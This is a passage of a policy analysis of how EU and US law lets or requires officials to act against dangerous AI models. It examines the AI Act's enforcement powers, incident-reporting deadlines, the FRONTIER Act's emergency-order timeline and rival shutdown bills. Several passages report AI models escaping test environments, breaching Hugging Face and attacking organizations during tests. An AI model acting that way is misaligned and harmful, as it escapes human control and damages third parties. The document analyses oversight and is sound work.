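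A panel of 60 independent experts can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level. Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025) gives the threshold as a simple majority of the panel's members, or at least 31 experts. The AI Office then has two weeks to decide whether to use its powers, according to the Future of Life Institute. This resembles a duty to decide within 30 days, but the office can decide to do nothing. It must inform the AI Board, which represents the member states, of any measure it takes, according to RGPD's *Article 90 Alerts of systemic risks by the scientific panel*, but that requirement does not cover a decision to take no measure.

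The Act's preamble is more emphatic than the article itself, which uses "may". According to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 163*, alerts "trigger follow-ups, such as investigations", but a preamble only helps to interpret a law. The panel also depends on the AI Office for evidence. It can ask the office to request documents from a developer. According to Springlex's *Article 16 Processing the request for assistance*, the office "shall assess" whether to do so, but it can refuse.

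Once the European Commission decides to evaluate a model, the developer can do little to resist. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted 13 days before the powers began, allows the Commission to demand the model's weights, its source code and the same access that the developer's employees have. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logs of the inspectors' activity, which should make it harder for the developer to learn the tests and train its next model to pass them.

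The AI Act sets different conditions for the changes the European Commission can demand. According to the Commission's *Article 93* page, it can ask a developer to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover paperwork, copyright and representation, but this clause doesn't include the safety duties in Article 55. The Commission can ask for measures to reduce a risk only if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern", so it normally has to examine a model before asking for better safeguards. It can ask for a recall, the most drastic measure, whenever that is "necessary and appropriate", though a court would probably expect strong evidence.

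Although these articles use the word "request", a developer that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with annual turnover of €40 billion, the maximum would be €1.2 billion. Article 94 gives developers procedural rights, and the July regulation gives them at least 21 days to respond to preliminary findings before any fine.

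If there is an urgent risk of serious damage and the Commission finds at first sight that a developer has broken the Act, it "may" order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. These measures are the nearest European equivalent to the US order that halted two Anthropic models in June 2026. The Commission also "may" open formal proceedings, but it "shall" close them if it finds no grounds for a fine.

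### National authorities and "sufficient reason"

Article 79 applies to national market surveillance authorities, which check whether products on sale are safe and lawful. An authority that has "sufficient reason to consider" that an AI system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights "shall" evaluate whether the system complies with the Act. If the system does not comply, the authority must require the company responsible to correct, withdraw or recall it within at most 15 working days. If the company does not, the authority must restrict or ban the system in its own country.

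An AI Office official who believes that a model is dangerous can lawfully take no action, but a national official who believes the same of a hiring tool must act. The national duty depends on the official's own judgment that there is "sufficient reason", which officials can dispute almost indefinitely. In *Dunlop v. Bachowski*, by contrast, a union member's complaint triggered the duty, and nobody could dispute whether a complaint had arrived.

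The Act does not specify how much evidence is sufficient to require an evaluation. If three rejected applicants complain that a hiring tool screens out people with disabilities, one authority might open an evaluation the same week, while another might wait for more complaints or accept the seller's statistics. Article 85 requires authorities to take complaints into account in their work, but not to evaluate the system each time. Article 79 therefore constrains an official who is persuaded by the evidence but would rather avoid a dispute with the company. It does much less to constrain an official who avoids looking closely enough to be persuaded, as US officials did after the coup in Egypt.

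Lawmakers could narrow this discretion by listing events that always count as sufficient reason, such as a serious incident reported by the developer or a ban in another member state. Rivals and campaigners would find those events harder to manufacture than complaints. A list would miss new kinds of danger, so authorities would still need the general test.

The duty also requires an authority to carry it out, and the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) acknowledged that enforcement depends on member states designating their authorities and giving them enough resources.

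### The postponed rules

For now, national authorities have fewer rules to enforce than lawmakers first planned. The Act entered into force in August 2024, and its bans on certain practices applied from February 2025. Its duties for developers of general-purpose models applied from August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. Developers of models released before August 2, 2025 have until August 2, 2027 to comply.

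The main rules for "high-risk" systems, which include many hiring tools, were due to apply in August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed amendments, known as the digital omnibus, that would delay them. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) explains that the proposal tied the delay to the readiness of technical standards. The final package set fixed dates instead, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The rules now apply from December 2, 2027, and from August 2, 2028 for systems built into regulated products. From December 2, 2026, the package also bans systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexually explicit depictions of people without their consent.

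An Article 79 evaluation checks a system against the Act's requirements, but many of those requirements do not apply to hiring tools until December 2027. The amendments kept the word "shall" in Article 79, but by postponing those requirements they greatly weakened the duty to evaluate for 16 months. They did not postpone the Commission's powers over general-purpose models.

### What the Code of Practice adds

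Article 55 states in general terms that developers must evaluate their models and report serious incidents. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the EU published on July 10, 2025, gives the details. Signing the code is voluntary, but a developer that does not sign still has to comply with the Act and show how it does so. Christoph lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories and names Meta as the most prominent developer that did not sign.

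The Code's safety and security chapter requires signatories to have independent outside evaluators test a model with systemic risk, in addition to their own tests. A developer can skip outside evaluation in two cases. The first is if the model is similar to, or at least as safe as, one already shown to be safe enough. The second is if the developer searched early for qualified evaluators and found none, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. The second exception is reasonable while few organizations can do this work, but it gives developers little reason to help more evaluators enter the field. Outside evaluators report their findings, and the developer decides whether to release the model.

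The rules on incidents have clearer deadlines. They run from the time when the signatory learns that its model was involved:

| Serious incident | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model or its escape | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

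A signatory must then update the AI Office at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and send a final report within 60 days of doing so. These are some of the firmest triggers in European AI policy, because a death or a breach takes less judgment to recognize than a "systemic risk", though the developer still has to conclude that its model was involved. The Code's deadlines bind only the developer, so the AI Office can receive a report about critical infrastructure within two days but has no deadline for responding.

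Other parts of the Code depend more on the developer's own judgment. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) compares European and American rules for models that companies use only internally. It finds that signatories must reassess a model when its capabilities change "materially", but that developers themselves determine which changes are material. Signatories must also send the regulator a detailed report when they place a model on the market. For a model that stays inside the company, the regulator gets mainly a general description of the company's safety procedures. Kwon and Casper note that a company may retrain an internal model continuously, with no release date to prompt a reassessment.

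Signing the Code also affects how closely the Commission scrutinizes a company. The Commission has said that it will focus on whether signatories follow the Code and that signatories will benefit from "increased trust". This saves staff time and rewards companies for accepting more detailed duties. But signatories build many of the most capable models, so the Commission may scrutinize those models least.

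### The first four months of enforcement

Before August 2026, the AI Office could only ask for cooperation. In March, an official said that larger developers had been reluctant to share information, including a summary of training data that the Act already required (Bertuzzi, *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance*, 2026). In May, Commission officials planned a trip to San Francisco to learn more about Claude Mythos Preview and ask for access to it (Bloomberg Law, *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model*, 2026).

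The AI Office's powers began on August 2, and it sent its first formal requests for information on August 24. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers in the EU, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of models with systemic risk got additional questions about Article 55. On September 1 the Commission said it had written to more than 30 companies, according to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026).

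Most of those letters may have been about copyright. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026), which summarizes reporting by Euractiv, describes copyright requests to more than 30 companies and separate security requests to selected developers of the most advanced models. In the security requests, the Commission asked how developers prevent people or other AI systems from stealing a model, what access they give outside evaluators, and what they do with the evaluators' recommendations. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said some developers did not get a security request because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with them.

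The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls "technical compliance dialogues" a "first tool of choice" for the AI Office and adds that the office "may" use its formal powers where dialogue is not enough. A developer can speak more frankly in private, and the office can correct a misunderstanding without a legal dispute. However, outsiders cannot tell whether a dialogue is productive or the developer is using it to delay.

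In one case the AI Office moved from dialogue to formal requests. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and breached Hugging Face, and Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had attacked three organizations during tests. Commission officials said on July 31 that they were in talks with both companies (Foo, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*). According to a Euronews report cited in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), the AI Office judged the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient and sent both formal requests in October.

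Formal proceedings could open in December or slip to January, people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays that report and the Commission's response that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies.

*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these incidents. The Act exempts research, and both breaches happened during testing. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. This dispute matters more than whether each power is permissive or mandatory, because the Commission has no breach to punish if the developers' duties do not cover a model in testing. A similar gap exists for a model that a company keeps out of Europe, because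 the Act applies to developers that place a model on the EU market.

By December 6, 2026, the Commission had not announced any evaluation of a model under Article 92, qualified alert, request for measures under Article 93, formal proceedings against a model's developer, or fine. This is weak evidence that the Commission is choosing not to use its powers, since an evaluation or alert could have been confidential. The scientific panel first met only in the summer, and the Commission plans to expand its capacity to evaluate models by 2027, according to IAPP's *A view from Brussels*. Christoph points to the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, under which the Commission opened proceedings against X within months but imposed no fines in the first year.

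Four months without an announced evaluation can reveal little about whether a regulator is active or reluctant. Suppose, for illustration, that an active regulator has a 10% chance of announcing an evaluation in that time and a reluctant one has a 2% chance. Someone who initially thought the two equally likely should, after four months of silence, put the chance that the regulator is reluctant at 52%. If the chances of an announcement within two years were 90% and 20%, two years of silence would raise that figure to 89%.

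Staffing could limit the office even if it is willing to act. Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* that Virkkunen told a member of the European Parliament the office had more than 140 employees before its powers began, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit. Christoph reports that Pour Demain, a think tank, has recommended at least 160 people by 2030 for supervising general-purpose models alone. The omnibus also gave the office more to do, including supervising AI systems whose provider also built the underlying model. An office with too few staff for its work has to choose its cases, which is a good reason for the law to say that it "may" act, though a reluctant office would give the same reason as an excuse.

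The requests are evidence against the simplest version of the claim that discretionary powers go unused. The AI Office used one within weeks and used it again when the voluntary answers were inadequate. But requesting information is the easiest of its powers to use, and the office did so soon after widely reported hacks, when doing nothing would have been embarrassing. It has not yet had to decide whether to withhold a popular model.

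### Twenty jurisdictions without a frontier developer

Few other governments have a comparable regulator. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, surveyed the EU and 19 other jurisdictions that host no frontier developer but have influence through their markets, their region or their rules. They counted a jurisdiction as hosting a frontier developer if a company headquartered there had trained a model using more than 10^26 operations, the computing threshold in California's law. France and Canada were borderline because Mistral AI and Cohere build general-purpose models below that threshold.

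The researchers read the original laws, guidance, strategies and draft legislation and coded them provision by provision, where most earlier surveys had only listed which documents each country had. They sorted the provisions into four areas:

- assessment of systemic risks
- evaluation and verification of models
- prohibitions, and ways to detect breaches of them
- reporting of serious incidents

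When they confirmed that a jurisdiction had nothing in an area, they recorded the absence as data so that it could not be mistaken for missing research. Outside experts helped verify the entries, and the figures are as of July 30, 2026.

Sixteen of the 20 jurisdictions had provisions in at least three areas, but only 22% of the provisions were in binding law. Almost every body that evaluates AI lacked the power to act on its findings. Outside the EU, no jurisdiction legally required a model's developer to have the model evaluated. In most of these places, an official who finds a dangerous model therefore has neither the power nor a duty to act, and can only pass the finding to someone else.

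The percentages are based on a count of clauses, so a country that divides one duty among ten clauses affects them more than a country that writes the same duty in one. The coding also records what the texts provide, not what officials do with them. Neither limitation much affects the finding about evaluation bodies, which depends on whether each body has a power at all.

Schwab and colleagues also discuss the writer Anton Leicht's skeptical argument that EU enforcement against frontier developers is politically fragile and that countries without such developers should concentrate on how people use AI. Most of the 20 already tend to do this, and their prohibitions cover what people do with a system nearly four times as often as what a system is capable of. An authority can usually enforce a rule about use only after somebody has broken it, when the harm may already have happened.

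## The FRONTIER Act and rival bills in the US Congress

The main federal bill on frontier AI is the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), H.R. 9925, which Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced in July 2026. It would require a private evaluator that found an imminent catastrophic risk in a model to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then halt the model but would not have to.

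LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors and shows that the bill went to two House committees on July 23. Kelley's *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (2026) reports that one sponsor, Suhas Subramanyam, pushed for a committee vote in September and for new language on containing models after OpenAI's models breached Hugging Face. In November another sponsor, Lori Trahan, was still revising the bill. If Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends on January 3, 2027, it will lapse and need to be reintroduced.

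### Developers and their evaluators

The bill would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to write rules, license evaluators and receive reports. It sorts developers into three tiers by revenue and AI spending over the previous 36 months.

| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or started training, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
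| Large frontier developer | Revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire a yearly auditor; report every three months on risks from internal use |
| Very large frontier developer | Revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion | Hire a licensed evaluator to judge whether its safeguards are adequate |

The evaluator, which the bill calls an "independent verification organization", checks whether a company follows its own framework and also judges whether the safeguards are good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. The bill defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping with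 a weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

The evaluator must report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, at least every six months. Its work covers models that a company uses only internally, and the Secretary's emergency power extends to development. This scope would avoid the dispute in Europe over whether the AI Act covers models that escape during testing.

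Each developer chooses its own evaluator, and an evaluator that wants to keep a client has a reason not to report an imminent catastrophe. The bill counters this mainly with the threat of losing the evaluator's license. The Under Secretary's rules must list findings that require revocation, including a finding that the evaluator neglected its duties or that models it had verified lacked adequate safeguards. In the second case, the evaluator can keep its license by showing that it reported the problem and recommended adequate corrections that the developer then failed to make. Keeping quiet about a problem therefore puts the license at greater risk than reporting it. A careless evaluator faces few other penalties, since the bill protects it from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless its willful misconduct caused death or serious injury.

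### A referral that nobody has to answer

Under Section 5(p), an evaluator "may" refer an ordinary violation to the Attorney General. If it determines that a model's inadequate safeguards pose an imminent catastrophic risk, it "shall" refer the matter to the Secretary as soon as practicable and within 72 hours.

The 72 hours start with the evaluator's own determination, so a reluctant evaluator could postpone making one. The bill partly addresses this by requiring a supplemental report within seven days when new information shows that an earlier favorable assessment no longer holds. The evaluator must state in the report whether the problem poses an imminent catastrophic risk. But it could still delay deciding that the earlier assessment no longer holds.

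Under section 8(a), the Secretary "may" issue an emergency order suspending or restricting the model. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan likewise calls the referral "mandatory" and says the emergency section "authorizes" the Secretary to act. The evaluator makes the referral "for consideration of an emergency order", but the July text does not require the Secretary to consider one, open a review, reach a decision, or tell the evaluator what happened.

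The drafters did write duties to answer other requests:

- If a federal or participating state official objects that a developer blacked out too much of a published assessment, the Under Secretary must rule on the objection within 30 days.
- If a developer applies for a hearing on a provisional order, the Secretary must hold it and decide within 30 days.
- If a developer asks the Secretary to lift an order, the Secretary must grant or deny the request within 14 days and explain a denial in writing.

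Section 8(g) also requires the Secretary to lift an order once the developer meets the order's conditions or the imminent risk has passed. A developer under an order can therefore count on a decision by a known date, but an evaluator with evidence of an approaching catastrophe has no such assurance.

Few people would learn that the Secretary had ignored a warning. Congress would receive a copy of each order within three days, and a report every six months on how the Secretary had used the emergency power. That report would have to list orders issued, renewed, rescinded or lapsed, but would not have to mention referrals or refusals. Developers would have to publish their regular assessments, with redactions, but not the supplemental reports, where an urgent warning would probably first appear. A state attorney general who had opted in to receive referrals might notice that no order had followed,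 but could not issue one.

A lawsuit over the Secretary's inaction would probably fail under *Chaney* and *Norton*, because the only specific step the bill requires at this stage is a referral, and the evaluator would already have made it.

### What makes a risk "imminent"

The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material chance of disaster. Read literally, a risk is present, and therefore imminent, as soon as that chance exists, even if any disaster is probably years away rather than the hours or days that "imminent" suggests. A model that could help a competent criminal build a biological weapon might qualify on the day its developer finishes training it.

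A developer would argue that this reading makes the word "imminent" pointless, and a judge might well agree. The ambiguity also affects evaluators, because the same definition determines when they must make a referral. The broad reading would require them to refer many models, and the Secretary would need discretion to sort through them. Under the narrow reading, referrals would be rare and alarming, and the Secretary would have little excuse for not acting on one. The drafters could resolve the ambiguity by specifying whether the danger or the harm must be imminent.

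### From day 0 to day 227

Under the emergency power, the Secretary first issues a provisional order based on a preliminary determination, and can replace it with a final order after making a full written finding. The timeline below assumes that the Secretary acts on the day a referral arrives, that the danger is too urgent to warn the developer first, and that everyone then uses all the time allowed.

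| Day | What happens | Required or optional |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The evaluator determines that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk | Depends on the evaluator's judgment |
| 3 | The evaluator's time to refer the matter runs out | Required |
| 3 | The Secretary serves a provisional order | Optional, with no deadline |
| 13 | The developer's time to apply for a hearing runs out | Optional |
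| 43 | The Secretary's time to decide after the hearing runs out | Required |
| 47 | The Secretary issues a final order, one day before the provisional order lapses | Optional |
| 137 | The final order lapses unless the Secretary has renewed it | Renewal is optional and needs a new finding |
| 227 | A first renewal of 90 days lapses | Further renewals are possible, each on a new finding |

The Secretary could delay the optional step on day 3 until day 30, or never take it. Once the Secretary takes it, further delay helps the developer, because a provisional order lapses 45 days after service, or seven days after the hearing decision if that comes sooner. If the developer applies for a hearing immediately and the Secretary decides on day 33, the order lapses on day 40.

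The Secretary can issue a final order only while the provisional order is still in force. If the developer has applied for a hearing, the Secretary must decide that application first. If the hearing officer fell two weeks behind, the provisional order could therefore expire, ending the restrictions on the model. The bill forbids a second provisional order against substantially the same activity unless the facts are materially different. This restriction would also apply if the Secretary let a final order lapse on day 137 by mistake.

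The ban on repeat orders stops a Secretary from keeping a model off the market indefinitely with a series of 45-day provisional orders, which courts can review only on constitutional grounds until a final order replaces them. But because only one order is available, a cautious Secretary with a worrying referral and incomplete evidence might wait to use it until the case is stronger, and the July text sets no limit on that delay.

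Another provision could discourage the Secretary from publishing methods for judging imminent risk. If the Secretary has published such methods, staff must apply them in a technical assessment before the Secretary makes a final finding. Section 8 doesn't require the Secretary to publish any. Publishing them would make decisions more predictable, but would also add a step to a process that may have only a few days left after the hearing. The bill could fix this by requiring the Under Secretary to publish methods in advance.

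An order would cover fine-tuned and merged versions of the model and, unless the Secretary decided otherwise, later models trained largely on its outputs. Each day of violation could cost up to $10 million, and a person who willfully violated an order could go to prison for up to 10 years. An order could be narrow, for example by barring one group of users or one purpose, or by allowing use only with certain safeguards.

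### Nobody else can act, and coverage can only shrink

Under the bill, federal officials, including the President, could restrict a frontier model for presenting an imminent catastrophic risk only through section 8. Any such action taken outside section 8 would be unenforceable, and the developer could sue. This would seem to rule out another export-control order like the one that halted two Anthropic models in June 2026, at least if officials gave imminent catastrophic risk as a substantial reason for it.

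Developers would gain a single, predictable procedure with a hearing and then recourse to a court. But the clause also makes the Secretary's inaction more consequential, because no other department could step in on the same grounds. The Secretary must consult the Under Secretary but doesn't need that official's agreement, and *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that the Secretary also appoints the Under Secretary. An Under Secretary who disagreed with a decision not to act would be challenging the person who appointed them.

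Section 3(f) of the bill allows the Under Secretary to raise the thresholds for computation, revenue and spending, but not to lower them. It also directs the Under Secretary to set each threshold at the level that best captures developers whose activities present catastrophic risk, taking better algorithms into account. These two provisions can conflict. Suppose a dangerous capability takes 5 × 10^26 operations to train today, and better algorithms cut the requirement by two-thirds each year. After two years it would take about 5.6 × 10^25 operations, which is below the computation threshold. The Under Secretary would then have good reason to lower the threshold, but only Congress could do so, by amending the law.

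The emergency power would not cover a model below the threshold either, because it applies only to frontier models. Officials could still use other laws against such a model, since the exclusivity clause is also limited to frontier models. The government could therefore have a dedicated procedure for a large, well-guarded model but have to improvise with other laws when a smaller model is more dangerous.

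The Secretary's emergency power covers every frontier developer, but the duty to refer applies only to evaluators of very large ones. A smaller company can have a frontier model without being required to have an evaluator. If a startup trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations, no evaluator with inside access would have to warn the Secretary about it, although the startup would have to report a critical incident.

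Officials can ask for more information at any time. Under section 5(h), the Under Secretary "may" require an extra assessment of a very large developer to check an evaluator's findings, see whether the developer has made corrections, or monitor a significant change in risk. The bill mentions a serious incident as one occasion for an extra assessment, but the assessment is optional even then. A permissive power is sensible here because some incidents will already have an obvious explanation. The bill would do more to catch negligent evaluators if it also required the Under Secretary to order a few assessments at random each year.

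Under the bill, the Under Secretary "shall review" every incident report from a developer and "may review" any report from a member of the public. This discretion over public reports keeps a small office from having to review thousands of complaints about ordinary chatbots. But an engineer who reports an incident that their employer has concealed would probably count as a member of the public, so reviewing the most valuable reports might be optional.

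*Congress moves at tech pace* criticizes the bill for another weakness in the same channel. Employees can report incidents confidentially, but the July text doesn't protect them from losing their jobs for doing so. Another proposal had included strong whistleblower protections. If employees stay silent and evaluators miss the problem, officials may never learn that they had grounds to use the emergency power.

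### Trahan's changes in November

On November 19, Trahan released a summary of an updated bill and promised that the full text would follow, according to Targeted News Service. Under the updated version, evaluators would have to recommend corrections, and officials could order developers to make them.

The July text is weaker on both points. An evaluator's report must include "any corrective actions recommended", so an evaluator could report a weakness and recommend nothing. The developer then has 14 days to describe what it has done or intends to do, and the evaluator has seven more days to say whether that is adequate. The developer must send the Under Secretary a post-assessment report containing the evaluator's opinion by day 30. A developer that missed these deadlines could face a penalty of up to $1 million a day, but one that met them and rejected every recommendation might face none,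 unless the Under Secretary's rules on "circumstances mandating corrective action" changed that.

Under the July text, an official who reads an unfavorable opinion would have few options between asking for another assessment and asking the Secretary for an emergency order. Neither would suit most problems. If an evaluator finds that a company's defenses against the theft of its model are too weak, that may not be an imminent catastrophe, but another report won't fix it. A power to order the company to improve its security would be much more suitable.

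Officials might also use such a power more readily than a drastic one, as with the EU's smaller deficit fines. But the revision, like the July version, requires the evaluator to act and lets the official choose whether to. An evaluator could recommend the same correction in three consecutive reports without the official ever ordering it.

### Rival shutdown powers

Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and his cosponsors unveiled a bill on July 23 that would give the emergency power to a different department, the Department of Homeland Security. The department could order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Companies would also need a working way to shut down their models. Baeza Garcia's *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (2026) describes a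 power to restrict risky models as well as shut them down.

Requiring the switch in advance is useful because a company that had never rehearsed a shutdown might not be able to carry one out quickly. The government would still decide whether to use the switch. The bill could also conflict with the FRONTIER Act, under whose exclusivity clause no other law authorizes such a restriction unless it expressly refers to section 8. If Congress passed both without coordinating them, a developer could argue that Homeland Security had no authority to halt a frontier model over an imminent catastrophic risk.

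In the Senate, Majority Leader John Thune has been negotiating a bill with Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Commerce Committee, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report on the terms. Developers of the most advanced models would have a duty of care to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and companies could challenge the decision in federal court. As of mid-September, the negotiators had published no text and were still discussing how much power the government would have.

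They also disagreed about who should run the safety tests. Klobuchar wanted any agreement to make developers work with government experts to verify and test their models. Who runs the tests affects an official's ability to find a danger more than it affects the power to block. An official who relies on the developer's own tests will have trouble finding a danger that the developer says is absent, whether the statute then permits or requires blocking.

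Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill, which Politico published on October 16. The Next Web reported that month, in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, that the draft would let the government block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The model would stay in use while the government tried to persuade a judge, whereas an order under the FRONTIER Act takes effect when the developer receives it, and a court can review it later.

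That would protect developers from a reckless or vindictive official, but it would make a reluctant official even less likely to act, since the government could lose in public before stopping anything. The draft also wouldn't require evaluators to have a license, so officials couldn't punish a negligent evaluator by revoking one. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Anthropic said the draft's wording on overriding state laws was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite that part.

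### Rules based on time

Other proposals set a fixed period for checking a model. A bill to create an AI Safety Board would give it 45 days of access. A June 2026 proposal that the Institute for Security and Technology annotated would have the government evaluate a model, but the developer could release it if the evaluation was late.

Under that default, a staff shortage has the same effect as approval. Suppose an office can finish eight evaluations in a quarter and developers submit twelve models. Four reach the market without a completed evaluation, though no official decided that they were safe. A developer might also benefit from submitting its model at the busiest time, or from answering the evaluators' questions slowly, unless the review period were paused while they waited. Under the reverse default, the four models would have to wait, which would give their developers a strong interest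 in the office being properly funded, but Congress would have to trust the office not to use delays to ban models without saying so.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested that a developer should wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, whether or not anyone has found a danger. He also wants the government to have the power to block risky training, but opposes a general pause.

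A mandatory wait of this kind avoids the problem the State Department faced over Egypt, because it begins without anyone having to make an embarrassing accusation and stays in place if officials do nothing. Someone still has to decide whether a model is "much stronger", but a developer can concede that without admitting that its product is dangerous, and will often want to advertise it.

But the rule would delay safe models as well as dangerous ones. A developer that produced a much stronger model every six months would spend 120 to 180 days a year, a third to a half of its time, unable to use its latest model for this work. The wait would achieve little unless someone used it to examine the model, so it would work best alongside outside testing, which Amodei's plan includes. After the 60 or 90 days, an official who had learned something alarming would again have to decide whether to act.

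The proposals also differ in what happens if nobody makes a decision.

| Proposal | Who would judge the danger | If nobody decides | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July text | The Secretary of Commerce, perhaps after an evaluator's referral | The model stays in use | In House committees; Trahan announced revisions on November 19 |
| Shutdown bill | The Department of Homeland Security | The model stays in use | Lieu unveiled it in the House on July 23 |
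| Senate negotiators' draft | The government, with testing arrangements in dispute | The developer can release the model | No published text in mid-September |
| Anthropic's draft | A court, after hearing the government's case | The model stays in use | Circulated in Congress; Anthropic promised changes |
| Amodei's wait | Nobody needs to | The developer still waits 60 to 90 days | A published outline |
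| June 2026 proposal | Government evaluators | The developer can ship the model | A proposal |

Congress has not passed any of these bills or the AI Safety Board bill. Another bill may follow, since Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline for bipartisan AI safety legislation on the same day as Trahan's summary (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026).

Even the groups pressing for the strictest law have mainly asked Congress to impose duties on companies. In a letter to the Senate on September 16, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and allied organizations, including Consumer Reports and Public Citizen, called for binding safety standards and mandatory independent audits. They asked Congress to "empower the government" to set those standards, but not to require an official to act when an audit found a danger.

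### Why the drafters might want a "may"

If Congress changed one word in section 8(a), so that the Secretary "shall" suspend any model that an evaluator refers, a private firm could take another company's product off the market before any official had examined the evidence. The evaluator might be mistaken or make a doubtful referral to protect its license. In the July text, the developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem before the Secretary issues an order, and the Secretary must show at a hearing that adequate evidence supports the order. Those protections would mean much less if the Secretary could not reject the evaluator's conclusion.

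A halt can also cost more than the harm it prevents. The smallest company that needs an evaluator has earned $5 billion in three years, or about $1.67 billion a year. If a 45-day order stopped all its revenue, it would lose about $205 million. The halt would be worthwhile if it had more than about a 21% chance of preventing a catastrophe that caused $1 billion in damage, the bill's minimum. A company that earned $50 billion a year would lose about $6.2 billion in the same 45 days. Preventing $1 billion in damage would not justify that loss even if the catastrophe were certain, but a 7% chance of preventing $100 billion in damage would.

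Lost revenue only roughly measures the cost of an order. An order against one model may not stop all of a company's income, and users may value a model at much more than they pay. The calculation also counts only property damage, and including a risk to thousands of lives would change the result. Still, the bill's definition covers harms of very different sizes, and a single mandatory response would be wrong for some of them. The power to issue a partial order reduces this problem. Congress could require the Secretary to impose some restriction after a confirmed finding but leave its extent open, so that a doubtful case might lead only to closer monitoring or fewer users.

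Supporters of the bill value its adaptability. One expert, quoted in a Trahan release reproduced by Capitol Releases, said that independent evaluators would make oversight adaptive "in a way static rules never could". Adaptability is a good reason to let evaluators choose their tests and officials choose the remedy. It does not justify letting the Secretary leave a referral unanswered, because a Secretary who was required to respond could still decide what the response should be.

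Political accountability is the argument for leaving the decision to the Secretary that best fits an emergency power. Halting a widely used model could disrupt hospitals, banks and government offices, and might give a foreign rival an advantage. The Secretary answers to the President and can face questions from Congress, whereas an evaluator has no democratic mandate to weigh these risks. But voters and legislators can judge the Secretary's choice only if they know about it. The July text would require that Congress be notified of every order but not of a refusal to issue one, so it provides accountability mainly for the decision to act.

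Congress could keep the discretion and correct that imbalance by adding a "comply or explain" sentence:

> Within 7 days of receiving a referral, the Secretary shall issue an order under this section or send the appropriate congressional committees a written determination declining to do so, with reasons.

The developer would still get a hearing and could still go to court. The committees could receive sensitive details in a classified annex, which the bill already allows for orders. The deadline is also specific enough for a court to enforce under *Norton*.

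A seven-day deadline may be too short to understand a new danger, and an official who has to answer quickly might refuse before investigating. The drafters could allow one extension of, say, another seven days, provided the Secretary restricts the model in the meantime. They would also have to exempt that restriction from the ban on repeat orders, or the Secretary might use up the only provisional order while still finding out whether the evaluator was right.

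## The US order that halted two Anthropic models in June 2026

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that invited AI developers to show the government their most capable models before release, but did not authorize anyone to require it. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export-control law to restrict two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and Anthropic shut both down worldwide. The department could choose whether to send its order, so the case is a good test of the claim that officials leave discretionary powers unused.

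### A voluntary review

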